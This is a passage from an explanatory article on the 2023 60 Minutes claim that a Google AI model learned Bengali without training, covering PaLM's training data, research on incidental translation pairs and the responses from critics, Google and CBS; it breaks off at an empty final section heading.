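# The 2023 60 Minutes segment on Google's AI and the claim that a model learned Bengali untrained

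## What did the programme say about Bengali, and who said it?

On 16 April 2023 *60 Minutes*, a weekly news programme on the American network CBS, broadcast a report on artificial intelligence (AI) at Google. The correspondent, Scott Pelley, interviewed several Google executives, including chief executive Sundar Pichai and senior vice president James Manyika. A little over a minute of the report dealt with Bengali, the main language of Bangladesh. Pelley told viewers that a Google program had adapted "on its own" to the language, which it "was not trained to know". AI researchers soon pointed out that the program's training data had included Bengali, and they criticised both CBS and Google for overstating what the program could do.

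The interviews came at an awkward time for Google. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and in February 2023 Microsoft linked its search engine, Bing, to similar technology. Fortune (2023) counted this among the biggest threats to Google's long-held place as the main gateway to the internet. Google responded with its own chatbot, Bard, which it opened to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. The launch announcement, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), called Bard "an early experiment", and Pichai also called it an experiment when Pelley asked him on the programme whether it was safe for society. Two days after the broadcast, *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google's PR offensive to highlight Bard's flaws* (Fordyce and Murray, 2023) described a worried and normally press-shy company that was now courting attention.

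Manyika had joined Google from the consultancy McKinsey in January 2022, in the new post of Senior Vice President of Technology and Society. He reported directly to the chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to McKinsey's *James Manyika*. He had a doctorate in AI and robotics from Oxford, and Pelley described his job as thinking about how AI and humanity would best live together.

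### Language models, prompts and parallel text

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next piece of text. Manyika explained this on the programme by saying "peanut butter and" and letting Pelley supply "jelly". The text the model learns from is its training data, which engineers count in tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. During training the model adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions. PaLM, the Google model in the Bengali example, has 540 billion parameters.

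A prompt is the text a user gives to a trained model. If it contains only a request, such as an instruction to translate a sentence into Bengali, researchers call the task zero-shot. If it first shows a few solved examples, they call the task few-shot. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's parameters, so the examples influence its predictions only during that exchange.

Parallel text is text paired with its translation, for example the same phrase in English and in Spanish. Developers usually train translation systems on it, but many languages have too little of it. A model can in principle be trained on a great deal of Bengali and English without any translated sentences connecting the two. Saying that a model has had no parallel text in a language is therefore a much weaker claim than saying it has had no text in that language. Google had publicly made the weaker claim about PaLM and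 Bengali eleven months before the broadcast.

### The demonstration of May 2022

Pichai (2022) introduced the example on 11 May 2022, in the opening speech of Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference. Google had recently announced PaLM (Pathways Language Model), then its largest language model, and Pichai wanted to show what it could do for people whose language is poorly represented on the web.

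The prompt held two examples, each a question in Bengali followed by an answer in Bengali and English, which makes this a few-shot task in the sense above. PaLM then received new questions in Bengali. When asked for the national song of Bangladesh, it correctly gave "Amar Sonar Bangla". Pichai said this was not very surprising, because one would expect to find that information in Bengali. His comment makes little sense unless PaLM had read Bengali text, and nobody on stage seems to have been trying to hide this.

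The second question was about popular pizza toppings in New York City. There is probably little written about this in Bengali, so a correct answer in Bengali suggested that the model could use what it had learned from English in another language. Pichai then said that "PaLM has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English" and that nobody had explicitly taught it to answer questions or to translate. Both statements are consistent with Bengali having been in the training data.

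The demonstration was weak evidence of translation, because the audience saw answers to only two questions and Pichai gave no measure of how well PaLM translated Bengali in general.

A Google vice president used looser wording on the company's blog that day. In *Understanding the world through language*, Ghahramani (2022) wrote that PaLM could "answer questions in new languages with very little additional training data". If this refers to the Bengali example, it is wrong to call two examples in a prompt training data, and misleading to call Bengali "new", since it was new only in the sense that Google had not set out to make PaLM translate it. A reader who knew nothing else would think the model had picked up an unfamiliar language from a few samples, which is close to what CBS told its viewers the following year.

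In the same speech, Pichai announced that Google Translate was gaining 24 languages through a "monolingual approach", in which a model learns to translate a language without ever seeing a direct translation of it. This is easily confused with the story about PaLM and Bengali, but it was a deliberate effort to build a translation system using text in the languages concerned. PaLM was a general model, and Pichai presented its Bengali as something it had picked up along with its other abilities.

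### The passage as broadcast

CBS News published *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* with a transcript of the report. *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, by the transcription company Rev, adds timestamps and has the same speakers in the same order.

| Time | Speaker | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| 11:59 | Pelley, narrating | The most mysterious issue is "emergent properties": some AI systems are "teaching themselves skills" nobody had expected of them, and the way they do it is poorly understood. One Google program "adapted, on its own" after a prompt in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". |
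| 12:30 | Manyika | "We discovered that with very few amounts of prompting in Bengali", the program "can now translate all of Bengali". Google now has a research effort to reach a thousand languages. |
| 12:44 | Pichai | People in the field call an aspect of "this" a "black box". "You don't fully understand", and one cannot quite tell why the system said something or got it wrong. There are some ideas, and understanding improves with time. |
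| 13:02 | Pelley, to Pichai | Google does not fully understand how it works, "and yet, you've turned it loose on society?" |
| 13:08 | Pichai | "I don't think we fully understand how a human mind works either." |
| 13:14 | Pelley, narrating | Was it from "that black box" that Bard drew its short story? |

Pelley says in narration that the AI program had no training in Bengali. No Google executive makes that claim on the air. Manyika speaks of prompting and translating, which fits the 2022 demonstration, but he does not say whether the model's training data included Bengali.

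Manyika's claim still goes much further than what Pichai had shown. Pichai had shown a model answering two questions, but Manyika says it can translate "all of Bengali", a phrase with no obvious meaning for a language with about a quarter of a billion speakers. His next sentence begins "So now, all of a sudden", which suggests that the thousand-language project grew out of this discovery. The discovery may have encouraged the project, but Google was already extending its translation service by the other method Pichai had described in 2022. It was also still far from a thousand languages. In Think with Google's *What the impact of AI means for businesses* (2023), an interview from the month before the broadcast, Manyika said Google translated just over 100. In *Reskilling the World for AI feat. Google's James Manyika*, he more accurately called the goal of a thousand a "moonshot".

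Neither transcript has a question before Manyika's remark or Pichai's first one. Each follows directly on someone else's words, so viewers naturally hear it as a continuation. This does little harm for Manyika, who names Bengali himself, but it matters more for Pichai, who mentions neither Bengali nor translation nor PaLM. His opening "this" could refer to whatever Pelley had just asked him. His complaint that one can't tell why a system "got wrong" some answer would suit a conversation about chatbot errors at least as well as one about an unexpected success in Bengali. Pelley's follow-up, about turning the system loose on society, also fits Bard, which Google had just released. Pichai may have been talking about Bengali, but the transcript does not show it. The many accounts in which he confirms that Google cannot explain how its AI learned the language depend on the order in which CBS placed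 the clips.

The distinction between the speakers was lost the same day. The programme's Twitter account announced that an AI program "spoke in a foreign language it was never trained to know", as quoted in Al-Sibai's *Google Surprised When Experimental AI Learns Language It Was Never Trained On*. Al-Sibai then wrote that Manyika had "admitted" as much, which he had not. Quartz described Manyika as discussing how the system "taught itself Bengali". Analytics India Magazine's *Did Google Bard Really Learn Bengali On its Own?* quoted Pelley's narration as Pichai's words and credited the skill to Bard. Readers of these reports had good reason to think that Google's leaders had themselves made the claim about training. CBS ran a report on Google's AI with Pelley and Pichai again on 9 July, according to the listing for CBS News' *The Revolution; Nicolas Cage* (2023).

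### Which program was it?

Pelley referred only to "one Google AI program". According to BuzzFeed News, as he spoke the screen showed someone typing questions in Bengali and a program answering in Bengali and English. The 2022 demonstration used the same format. A CBS spokesperson confirmed to The Daily Beast that the passage was about PaLM, not Bard.

Many people understandably thought the Bengali claim was about Bard. Bard had filled most of the preceding ten minutes, and Pelley returned to a story it had written straight after the "black box" exchange. Viewers had no way of knowing that the programme had briefly switched to a different system.

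The two did have something to do with each other by then, so the confusion was not total. Bard went on sale to nobody, but it did go through several versions in a few weeks:

- At its launch on 21 March, Bard ran on what Hsiao and Collins called a lightweight version of LaMDA, an earlier Google model built for conversation. They listed more languages among the things that Google still meant to add.
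- At the end of March, Pichai told the New York Times that Google would soon move Bard to "more capable PaLM models". He compared the first version to a souped-up Honda Civic in a race against more powerful cars, a remark that Verdict reports. The largest LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, by the figures in SiliconANGLE (2023), or about a quarter of PaLM's number.
- On 31 March the head of the Bard project, Jack Krawczyk, said that Google had now brought PaLM into Bard to improve its mathematics and logic. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Bard Now Better At Math & Logic By Using PaLM* (2023) has the announcement.
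- On 10 April, six days before the broadcast, Google's public list of changes to Bard recorded the same improvement. Tom's Guide's *Google Bard launches 'Experiment updates'* explained it as a combination of PaLM with the existing LaMDA model.
- On 10 May, more than three weeks after the broadcast, Google moved Bard to PaLM 2, the successor to PaLM, as Android Authority's *Google Bard gains a huge upgrade thanks to PaLM 2* (2023) reported.

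On the night of the broadcast, Bard was a LaMDA chatbot with some PaLM in it, so BuzzFeed News was only partly right to call PaLM the technology that powers Bard. Either way, the Bengali example came from PaLM. Pichai had shown it in May 2022, ten months before Bard was open to anyone.

### What else Manyika told CBS

Much of what Manyika said elsewhere in the report was sober and is hard to reconcile with the idea of a model learning a language without training on it. After the peanut butter example, he said that the model "tries to predict the most probable next words, based on everything it's learned". If so, anything a model can do in Bengali must come from text it has learned from. Pelley also reported, citing Manyika, that Bard had read "most everything on the internet". That was certainly an exaggeration, and it was said specifically of Bard, but a viewer who remembered it a few minutes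 later might have wondered how a Google model could have missed one of the most widely spoken languages in the world.

Pelley remarked that Bard appeared to be thinking. Manyika answered that these systems are not sentient or aware of themselves, and that "there's nobody there." He said he was not surprised that their behaviour sometimes looks as if somebody were behind it, because they have learned from books and novels in which people express their feelings and thoughts.

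In the report's clearest example of failure, Manyika asked Bard about inflation, and it wrote a short essay on economics and recommended five books. CBS looked up the books some days later and found that none existed. Pichai said that all models produce such inventions, which the industry calls hallucinations, and that nobody had solved the problem. The producers reported no similar check of the statement about Bengali, although Google had published a description of PaLM's training data the year before.

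## Had the model been trained on Bengali, and how did it come to translate?

Google trained PaLM on Bengali and published the figures in 2022 in the paper that introduced the model. Drawing on that paper, BuzzFeed News reported that Bengali made up 0.026% of the training data, and The Daily Beast reported roughly 194 million Bengali tokens. The two figures roughly agree, since 0.026% of PaLM's 780 billion training tokens is about 203 million.

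Bengali's share is tiny because English took up most of the data. *Multilingual Large Language Models and Curse of Multilinguality* (Gurgurov, Bäumel and Anikina, 2024) puts the non-English part at about 22%, in a model trained on 124 languages. But even at three tokens per Bengali word, 194 million tokens would come to some 65 million words, or about 650 novels of 100,000 words each.

This goes a long way towards explaining how PaLM could write Bengali. It does not explain how PaLM could translate it.

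### Translations that nobody put there

Pichai had told the 2022 conference that PaLM had never seen Bengali sentences paired with English ones. In May 2023, a month after the broadcast, *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) reported tens of thousands of such pairs in the training data. Cherry and Foster worked at Google. The researchers were looking for "incidental bilingualism", meaning text in two languages that had been included in the data unintentionally. About half of PaLM's data was social media conversation and another 27% was web pages, and both contain translations that people have posted.

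The researchers first cut the data into passages of up to 2,048 tokens, none of which ran from one document into another. A program then labelled each token with its language. A passage counted as bilingual if it had a run of at least ten English tokens and a run of at least five in another language. (The bar for English was higher because the program tended to see English where there was none.)

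Many bilingual passages contain no translation. The researchers read 100 English–French passages themselves and found that 55 had none. Some were forum conversations that switched languages, some cited French titles, and some were unrelated texts that shared a web page. Twenty passages contained translations. Another 20 had a looser connection, such as an English essay that paraphrased a French quotation, and five were labelling errors.

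To find the translations automatically, the researchers used a second program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, whatever language they are in. For each sentence in the passage's less common language, they looked for the closest match in the other language and kept the pair if the match was close enough. They then threw out pairs whose sentences differed too much in length, were almost identical, or were in the same language.

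In all, 1.4% of the passages were bilingual and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence. Briakou and colleagues give the total as over 30 million sentence pairs across 44 languages, although their counts for the separate languages add up to only about 28 million. Here is Bengali beside three other languages:

| Language | Passages in that language only | Passages mixed with English | Passages containing translations | Sentence pairs with English |
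|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 109,994,921 | 6,743,637 | 1,929,032 | 6,618,381 |
| Hindi | 1,356,198 | 250,512 | 42,737 | 121,092 |
| Bengali | 826,933 | 64,012 | 16,138 | 43,046 |
| Gujarati | 146,990 | 5,662 | 1,514 | 5,333 |

Pichai's statement was therefore wrong. It was probably an honest mistake, because nobody had added translations on purpose and Google may not have looked for any by May 2022. That excuse was weaker by April 2023, when CBS aired its report. A study of this size takes much longer than a month, so two Google researchers were very probably already working on it by then.

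Some of the 43,046 pairs are surely false matches. Briakou and colleagues expected their tools to be less accurate for languages with little text online, and they checked the pairs' quality only for French. A translation system trained on the French pairs did almost as well as one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection. But the search also missed translations of single words and phrases, and any translation that fell into a different passage from its original. Even if half of the Bengali pairs were wrong, PaLM would still have seen more than 20,000 correct ones.

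### What the prompt did

Manyika told CBS that the model could translate Bengali with "very few amounts of prompting." Briakou and colleagues tested how much the prompt matters, using 1,012 sentences from English Wikipedia that people had translated into all 44 languages.

They scored PaLM's output by comparing it with the human translation, using two metrics that run from 0 to 100. BLEU counts the runs of one to four words that the two versions share, and lowers the score if the machine's version is too short. chrF counts shared runs of characters instead, so a word with the right stem but the wrong ending still gets partial credit. The researchers used chrF for translations from English and BLEU for translations into English, so scores in the two directions can't be compared.

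The simplest prompt was "English:" followed by the sentence to translate and then "Bengali:". A second version named each language in its own script. A third used the original labels but began with five translated sentences.

| Prompt | English to Bengali (chrF) | Output actually in Bengali | Bengali to English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language names in English, no examples | 27.8 | 66.5% | 30.8 |
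| Each language named in its own script, no examples | 43.5 | 99.5% | 28.6 |
| Language names in English, five examples | 47.2 | 100% | 35.4 |

With the plain prompt, a third of PaLM's answers were not in Bengali. An answer in the wrong script scores close to zero, so the answers that were in Bengali must have averaged around 42, nearly as high as with the second prompt. Writing the word "Bengali" in Bengali mostly made clear which language to write, and taught the model very little about the language itself.

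The same model translated very poorly with two-letter language codes as labels, scoring below 1 when translating into Bengali. Such codes appeared before French or German translations in the training data, but the researchers found none for the languages with the least text, including Bengali.

Manyika was right that a little prompting made a large difference, but five sentences are too few to teach a language, so the prompting drew out an ability PaLM already had. "All of Bengali" was also an exaggeration. With five examples, PaLM scored 35.4 BLEU translating from Bengali into English and 47.2 translating from French versions of the same sentences. Its Bengali translation was useful, but well short of what it could do in a language with more data.

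### How much the sentence pairs explain

Finding translations in the training data does not prove that PaLM learned to translate from them. Languages with more text also had more translation pairs, with a very strong correlation (0.94), so the counts alone are not enough to separate the effect of the pairs from the effect of training on more text.

Briakou and colleagues trained small versions of PaLM with and without the passages that contained translations, which made up only 0.5% of the training examples. They replaced the removed passages with other text. For the four languages with the most data (French, German, Spanish and Italian), removing the passages cut a 1-billion-parameter model's average score for translation into English from 12.5 to 5.1 BLEU when the prompt contained no examples. An 8-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. With five examples in the prompt,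 removing the passages cut the larger model's score by 3 points.

The experiment provides very little evidence about Bengali. Even with five examples, the 8-billion-parameter model scored only about 5.8 BLEU from Bengali into English with the pairs and 2.8 without them, so neither version could really translate. Both were trained on about 105 billion tokens, against PaLM's 780 billion, and PaLM had 67 times as many parameters. The trend from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters suggests that the pairs may matter less in a model as large as PaLM, but a trend from two sizes is weak evidence.

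Later work has strengthened the case that translations included in training data by accident matter. *Just Go Parallel* (2025), which set out to extend the results on PaLM, found that the amount of bilingual text in mostly English data significantly affected how well a model translated, even when nobody had added translations on purpose. It also found that models given all their parallel text at the start of training lost the ability to translate once that text ran out.

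The clearest experiment is by Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models of 1.35 billion parameters from scratch on English and either French, German or Spanish. About 2% of the documents contained both languages. Removing these cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Putting back only the documents with real translations, about a seventh of those removed, raised the score to 20.2, while putting back documents that merely mixed the languages raised it only to 12.4.

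Many of the translations came from sources such as doctoral theses with abstracts in two languages, online dictionaries and travel listings. When trained without them, the model often failed to write in the requested language. When asked for German, it produced German only 44% of the time, and most of its other answers were in English. PaLM had a milder version of this problem with Bengali under the plain prompt, even though its training data included translations.

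### What carries over between languages

The rest of the explanation is transfer, which means using in one language something learned in another. A model uses the same parameters for all its languages. If a Bengali sentence and an English sentence with the same meaning produce similar patterns inside the model, much of what it learned to do with English will also work in Bengali.

Shao and colleagues looked for such patterns in 3,000 sentences and their translations, checking how often a sentence's closest match inside the model was its own translation. At a middle layer, this happened 93.7% of the time in the ordinary model and 92.5% in the model trained without bilingual documents. The drop was larger for single words, from 68.7% to 55.1%. So a model can match whole sentences across languages with hardly any translations to learn from, but it matches individual words less reliably. One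 model trained without bilingual documents translated "kids" as the German word for "family".

This vagueness ruins translation but harms other tasks much less. Without bilingual documents, scores for understanding and reasoning barely changed. The score fell by about a tenth on one test of answering questions across languages and rose slightly on another.

A model might have answered the pizza question in the 2022 demonstration after seeing few translations or none. But the ability Manyika claimed on CBS, translating whole sentences, probably depended much more on translation pairs.

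These results may not carry over fully to Bengali, since all the languages Shao and colleagues tested use the Latin alphabet. *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) trained small models on text that mixes two languages within a sentence. Mixing English and Dutch helped the models when they were later trained for particular tasks, and it did not harm their general knowledge of the languages. Mixing English and Chinese damaged that knowledge, especially of Chinese. In the PaLM study, an 8-billion-parameter model trained almost entirely on English could translate into English only from languages in the Latin alphabet, such as French and Spanish.

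PaLM's training data includes close relatives of Bengali, among them Hindi, Nepali and Marathi, and related languages can help a great deal with translation. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, showed this with Romansh, a Swiss language that has several written varieties. They further trained a small model on translations from four of the varieties, along with some other languages, then tested it on two varieties they had held back. Its score into German rose from 24 to 42 chrF, with no dictionary or examples in the prompt. The training included a dialect closely related to one of the two, so the test was a little easier than it looks. PaLM probably got similar help from Hindi, though Briakou and colleagues did not measure it.

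### Can a model use a language it has never met?

Some critics of the broadcast made a more general claim. BuzzFeed News quoted Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who had worked at Google, as writing that AI can't speak well-formed languages "that you've never had access to". According to The Daily Beast, M. Alex O. Vasilescu, a researcher at MIT, wrote on Twitter that a model could not respond in Bengali unless its training data contained Bengali or an overlapping language.

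Tanzer and colleagues have since devised a test of something close to this, using Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua. Kalamang has virtually no written texts, but a linguist has described it in a long grammar book, according to *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026). The researchers gave models a prompt containing material from the book, a word list and some translated sentences, and asked for new translations. *Cartridges* (2025) puts the number of translated sentences at 375.

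*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for translation from English into Kalamang. The best model in the original study reached 45.8 chrF, and a human linguist doing the same task reached 57.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, later reached 59.1.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) showed in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that Gemini mostly did not learn a language from reading a grammar. They split the book into its translated examples and its explanations of grammar, and gave a smaller Gemini model each part separately. They scored the results with chrF++, a version of chrF that also takes word order into account.

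| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Grammar explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the examples. The whole book gave slightly better results in one translation direction, but Aycock and colleagues traced this to the extra vocabulary in the explanations. They also criticised the original test for using only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and for its human comparison, because the linguist may have learned from the test itself. Shaw and colleagues got a similar result with Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers in and around Nigeria. Translated sentences helped most, and a grammar without them was not enough.

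In the newest of these experiments, Šnajdr and colleagues put reference material in the prompt and rewarded small models for how closely their translations matched a correct one. They then tested the models on Kalamang, which they had left out of this training. The better model scored 34.6 chrF translating into Kalamang when its prompt included a dictionary, translated sentences and grammar passages. Removing the grammar passages in both training and testing lowered the score by only 1.5 points, while removing the dictionary lowered it by 8.4 and removing the translated sentences lowered it by 7.3.

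One example shows how much the model depended on this material. A Kalamang sentence meant "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold." With the material in the prompt, the model translated it as "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold." Without it, the model produced "Rustam sees and hears the sound", which is fluent English, but only the name is correct.

Vasilescu's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, because a model can translate a language missing from its training data if the prompt supplies enough of it. Mitchell's wording is more accurate, since a dictionary in the prompt is a kind of access. When neither the training data nor the prompt contained material in the language, the models could translate almost nothing.

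PaLM could not have learned Bengali this way. The Kalamang book is about 100,000 tokens long, while PaLM was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. The prompt that Pichai showed in 2022 contained two examples.

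## What did the critics charge, and how did Google and CBS reply?

Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had previously co-led Google's AI ethics team, responded to the broadcast on Twitter the next day, 17 April 2023. Other critics and reporters took much of their evidence from her thread, which drew on Google's own publications.

### Margaret Mitchell's thread

CBS had not named the program. Mitchell pointed out that in 2022 Google had shown PaLM answering questions in Bengali, and she correctly assumed that CBS meant the same system. Having to make that assumption may be why she wrote only that it "most likely was trained on Bengali", as quoted in AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023).

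She then turned to PaLM's datasheet, the part of Google's paper that describes the training data, and found Bengali among the languages. (Fox News gave its share as .006%, which must be a mistake, since that would be about 47 million tokens and the datasheet lists roughly 194 million.)

To Mitchell, what Pelley had described as a program adapting on its own was just how prompting works. A model trained on Bengali and prompted in Bengali will "quite easily slide into what it knows of Bengali", she wrote, according to BuzzFeed News.

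Her evidence disproves the sentence that CBS broadcast, but it doesn't explain how PaLM could translate Bengali, which takes more than having Bengali text in its training data. Google relied on that gap in its reply.

Mitchell also made charges about Google's motives and its executives' understanding, which are harder to test. She wrote that spreading belief in AI's "magic" properties among millions of viewers served Google's PR goals, and called this "disinformation". In another post, quoted by The Daily Beast, she suspected that Google's executives "literally don't understand how it works" and had an incentive not to find out.

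Disinformation usually means a falsehood spread on purpose, so the word doesn't easily fit executives who didn't know the truth. AIwire understood Mitchell's answer to be that Google was choosing to stay ignorant. That doesn't fit Pichai very well, because his 2022 remark about the national song suggests he knew PaLM had been trained on Bengali text. He could therefore have recognised that CBS's sentence was wrong, which makes his later silence harder to excuse. There is no comparable evidence of what Manyika knew about PaLM's training data. Google stood to gain from an impressive story a month after launching Bard, but that doesn't prove anyone set out to mislead.

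Google fired Mitchell in 2021 after she used an automated script to search her emails for evidence supporting her colleague Timnit Gebru, whom it had also dismissed, according to Analytics India Magazine. AIwire traces both dismissals to a paper criticising large language models, co-written by Emily Bender, another critic of the broadcast. This history is a reason for some caution about Mitchell's reading of the executives' motives, but it has no bearing on the datasheet, which anyone could check.

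### "All of Bengali"

Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, focused on Manyika's claim that the program could now translate "all of Bengali". She asked on Twitter what that meant and how Google had tested it. She told BuzzFeed News that it was an "unscoped, unsubstantiated claim", meaning that Manyika had not said what it covered or given evidence for it.

She was right on both counts. Pichai had made a better-supported claim in 2022 about the 24 languages Google was adding to Google Translate. He said Google had worked with native speakers and institutions, and had found the translations good enough to be useful. Manyika offered nothing similar for Bengali. The scores that Briakou and colleagues later published came from Wikipedia sentences, which are a reasonable test of encyclopaedia prose but a poor test of conversation, poetry or regional dialects.

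Bender also wrote that Manyika's statement ignored or hid the Bengali text in the training data. "Ignored" is fair, but "hid" is harder to defend because Google had published the figures a year earlier. Very few viewers, however, would have known where to find them.

Bjarnason (2023), in *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*, also quotes her as writing that if you "create ignorance about the training data", the system's performance will of course be surprising. This criticism is too harsh for the Bengali text, because Google had counted it. It applies much better to the paired sentences that Pichai had believed were absent. He was impressed in 2022 partly because Google did not fully know what was in its own data.

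Her broadest complaint was about accountability. She told BuzzFeed News that if technology leaders persuade people that their systems have mysterious properties, appropriate regulation becomes harder to write, and companies can shift responsibility onto the systems. The Bengali story fits this worry because a viewer who thinks a program can pick up languages unaided has little reason to ask what Google trained it on.

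### The case against CBS

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute and no relation to Margaret, wrote on Twitter that she hoped a journalist would review the whole segment "as a case study in how *not* to cover AI". Abeba Birhane, a fellow at Mozilla, called the interview "irresponsible". Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, said *60 Minutes* had accepted the story uncritically, without consulting a credible AI scholar or technology journalist.

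What aired supports Merchant's charge, though he could not have known whom the producers had called. All six named interviewees worked for Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind: Pichai, Manyika, Sissie Hsiao, Raia Hadsell, Demis Hassabis and Vincent Vanhoucke. The only critics in the broadcast were unnamed people who thought AI was moving too fast. An outside researcher would probably have caught the mistake about Bengali, as Margaret Mitchell did within a day.

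Bender went further and accused Pichai and *60 Minutes* of "working in concert" to promote AI hype, according to Fox News. The phrase implies more coordination than anyone has shown. Google gave CBS access to its executives and laboratories, and CBS aired a mostly admiring report, but this often happens in business journalism without any agreement about what to say.

Some of the criticism also went too far. The Daily Beast wrote that PaLM "didn't teach itself a new skill". That correction is fair if the skill is writing Bengali, but less clearly so if it is translation, because nobody at Google had set out to teach the model to translate.

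### Google's reply

Google's spokesperson, Jason Post, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never claimed that PaLM was not trained on Bengali. He said Google had trained it on "basic sentence completion" in many languages, including English and Bengali, but had not trained it to translate, to answer questions in a question-and-answer format, or to carry information across languages while answering. Post said PaLM had learned these "emergent capabilities on its own", which he called "an impressive achievement".

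This defence is stronger than much of the coverage suggested. A program trained only to continue text can turn out to do several tasks that its developers never gave it. The critics' strongest evidence, the Bengali in the datasheet, does not refute this, because Post conceded that point at once.

Post's denial also holds up. Neither Pichai in his 2022 speech nor Manyika on CBS said that PaLM had no Bengali in its training data. Ghahramani's blog post comes closest with its reference to "new languages", which is only a careless phrase. But Post was answering a narrow charge. Google did not need to make the false claim itself once CBS had made it to a national audience, and in his statement, as BuzzFeed News reported it, Post did not say that CBS was wrong.

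Post was right that Google had not trained PaLM on translation as a separate task, but Briakou and colleagues found about 43,000 Bengali-English sentence pairs in its training data. When a Bengali sentence comes just before its English translation, a model learning to predict the next piece of text is also being trained to translate, whatever its developers intended. The phrase "on its own" therefore leaves out the people who wrote those translations, whose work probably contributed to PaLM's ability in Bengali, though it may not account for all of it.

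Briakou and colleagues did not look for questions and answers, but about half of PaLM's training data was social media conversation, where people constantly ask and answer questions, so the format very probably appeared many times. Post's third item is stronger. People seldom ask something in Bengali and get a reply in both Bengali and English, as PaLM gave on stage, and a model would have to combine several things it had learned to produce one.

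Post did not repeat Pichai's claim that PaLM had never seen parallel sentences, the one part of Google's story that its own researchers disproved the following month. He may have left it out deliberately or just for brevity.

### What CBS said and left unsaid

CBS told The Daily Beast which program it had meant, but at the time it did not publicly address whether PaLM had learned a language without training on it. The network did not answer BuzzFeed News on the record or Fox News at all.

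The false sentence remained in the online transcript. In an editor's note at the bottom of the page, CBS News says it edited the text "to accurately reflect the video above". That note concerns only whether the transcript matches the video, so the transcript could still contain any factual errors Pelley spoke. A shorter companion article, CBS News' *The AI revolution*, leaves out Bengali, but it also leaves out much else, so the omission is poor evidence that anyone at CBS had doubts.

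CBS showed the report again on 9 July, nearly three months after Mitchell's thread. The listing, CBS News' *7/9/2023* (2023), describes it in one line as "exploring the human-like side of AI at Google" and mentions no correction, but this is too brief to establish whether the same sentence aired again.

Twitter users were quicker, and by 18 April someone had drafted a Community Note, a correction that users write and rate. It said that the model "was in fact trained on Bengali texts" and linked to Mitchell's thread, disputing almost the exact words of *60 Minutes*' own tweet. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023) records that one participant rated the note helpful, which is not enough for Twitter to show it to everyone.

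### Who was responsible?

CBS was responsible for the false sentence. Its correspondent, Pelley, read it as narration, and its producers could have checked it against Google's published figures. Pelley ended the report by joking that it was made with "100% human content", which suggests that a chatbot did not write the sentence.

Google bears a smaller share of the blame. Manyika exaggerated and left out the one fact that would have made the example easy to understand. Google later explained itself to BuzzFeed News but did not respond to The Daily Beast or Fox News. The Daily Beast noted at the time that Pichai had stayed silent. Neither he nor Manyika appears to have publicly corrected the claim since, though either could have done so in a single post.

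Google's statements about PaLM and Bengali also changed a good deal in eleven months:

| Date | Speaker | Was there Bengali in the training data? | How PaLM came by its ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May 2022 | Pichai, on stage | Implied | It had never seen parallel sentences, and nobody had explicitly taught it to translate |
| 11 May 2022 | Ghahramani, on the company blog | Not mentioned, though "new languages" suggests not | "Very little additional training data" |
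| 16 April 2023 | Manyika, on CBS | Not mentioned | "Very few amounts of prompting" |
| April 2023 | Post, to BuzzFeed News | Yes | Training on sentence completion, then "on its own" |

Of the four, only Post said outright that Google had trained PaLM on Bengali, and he said it after critics had published the evidence. Manyika's account was too vague to test. Pichai's was the most specific, so researchers could later show that part of it was wrong.

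Nobody has publicly explained how CBS arrived at its sentence. A journalist who heard Pichai's 2022 claim without the word "parallel" might write roughly the same thing. Post's statement that PaLM was "not trained to know how to" translate also closely resembles Pelley's "not trained to know". Someone at Google may have used the phrase when briefing the producers, and CBS may have dropped the part about translation. Or Post may have been echoing the broadcast.

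### Did Bengali lead to the thousand-language project?

Manyika told CBS that "now, all of a sudden" Google had a research effort to reach a thousand languages. The dates give this only limited support, because work on the 24 languages that Pichai announced for Google Translate in May 2022 must have been well under way before his audience saw PaLM answer a question about pizza.

Google announced its 1,000 Languages Initiative in November 2022, six months after the demonstration. PaLM's Bengali could have encouraged the company to set such a large target. Ghahramani had already connected the two lines of work in May, when he credited "Pathways-related models" (Pathways was the system Google used to train PaLM) with breaking down language barriers and gave the 24 new languages as the clearest example. But "all of a sudden" was wrong, because the initiative was five months old by the time of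 the broadcast and the translation research behind it was older.

The phrase is also misleading about the work involved. Google Research's page on expanding its language coverage uses the heading "Every model starts with data" and describes gathering web pages, recorded speech and video transcripts for each language. Google would have little reason to do this if it expected its models to learn languages from a few prompts.

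### How the claim spread

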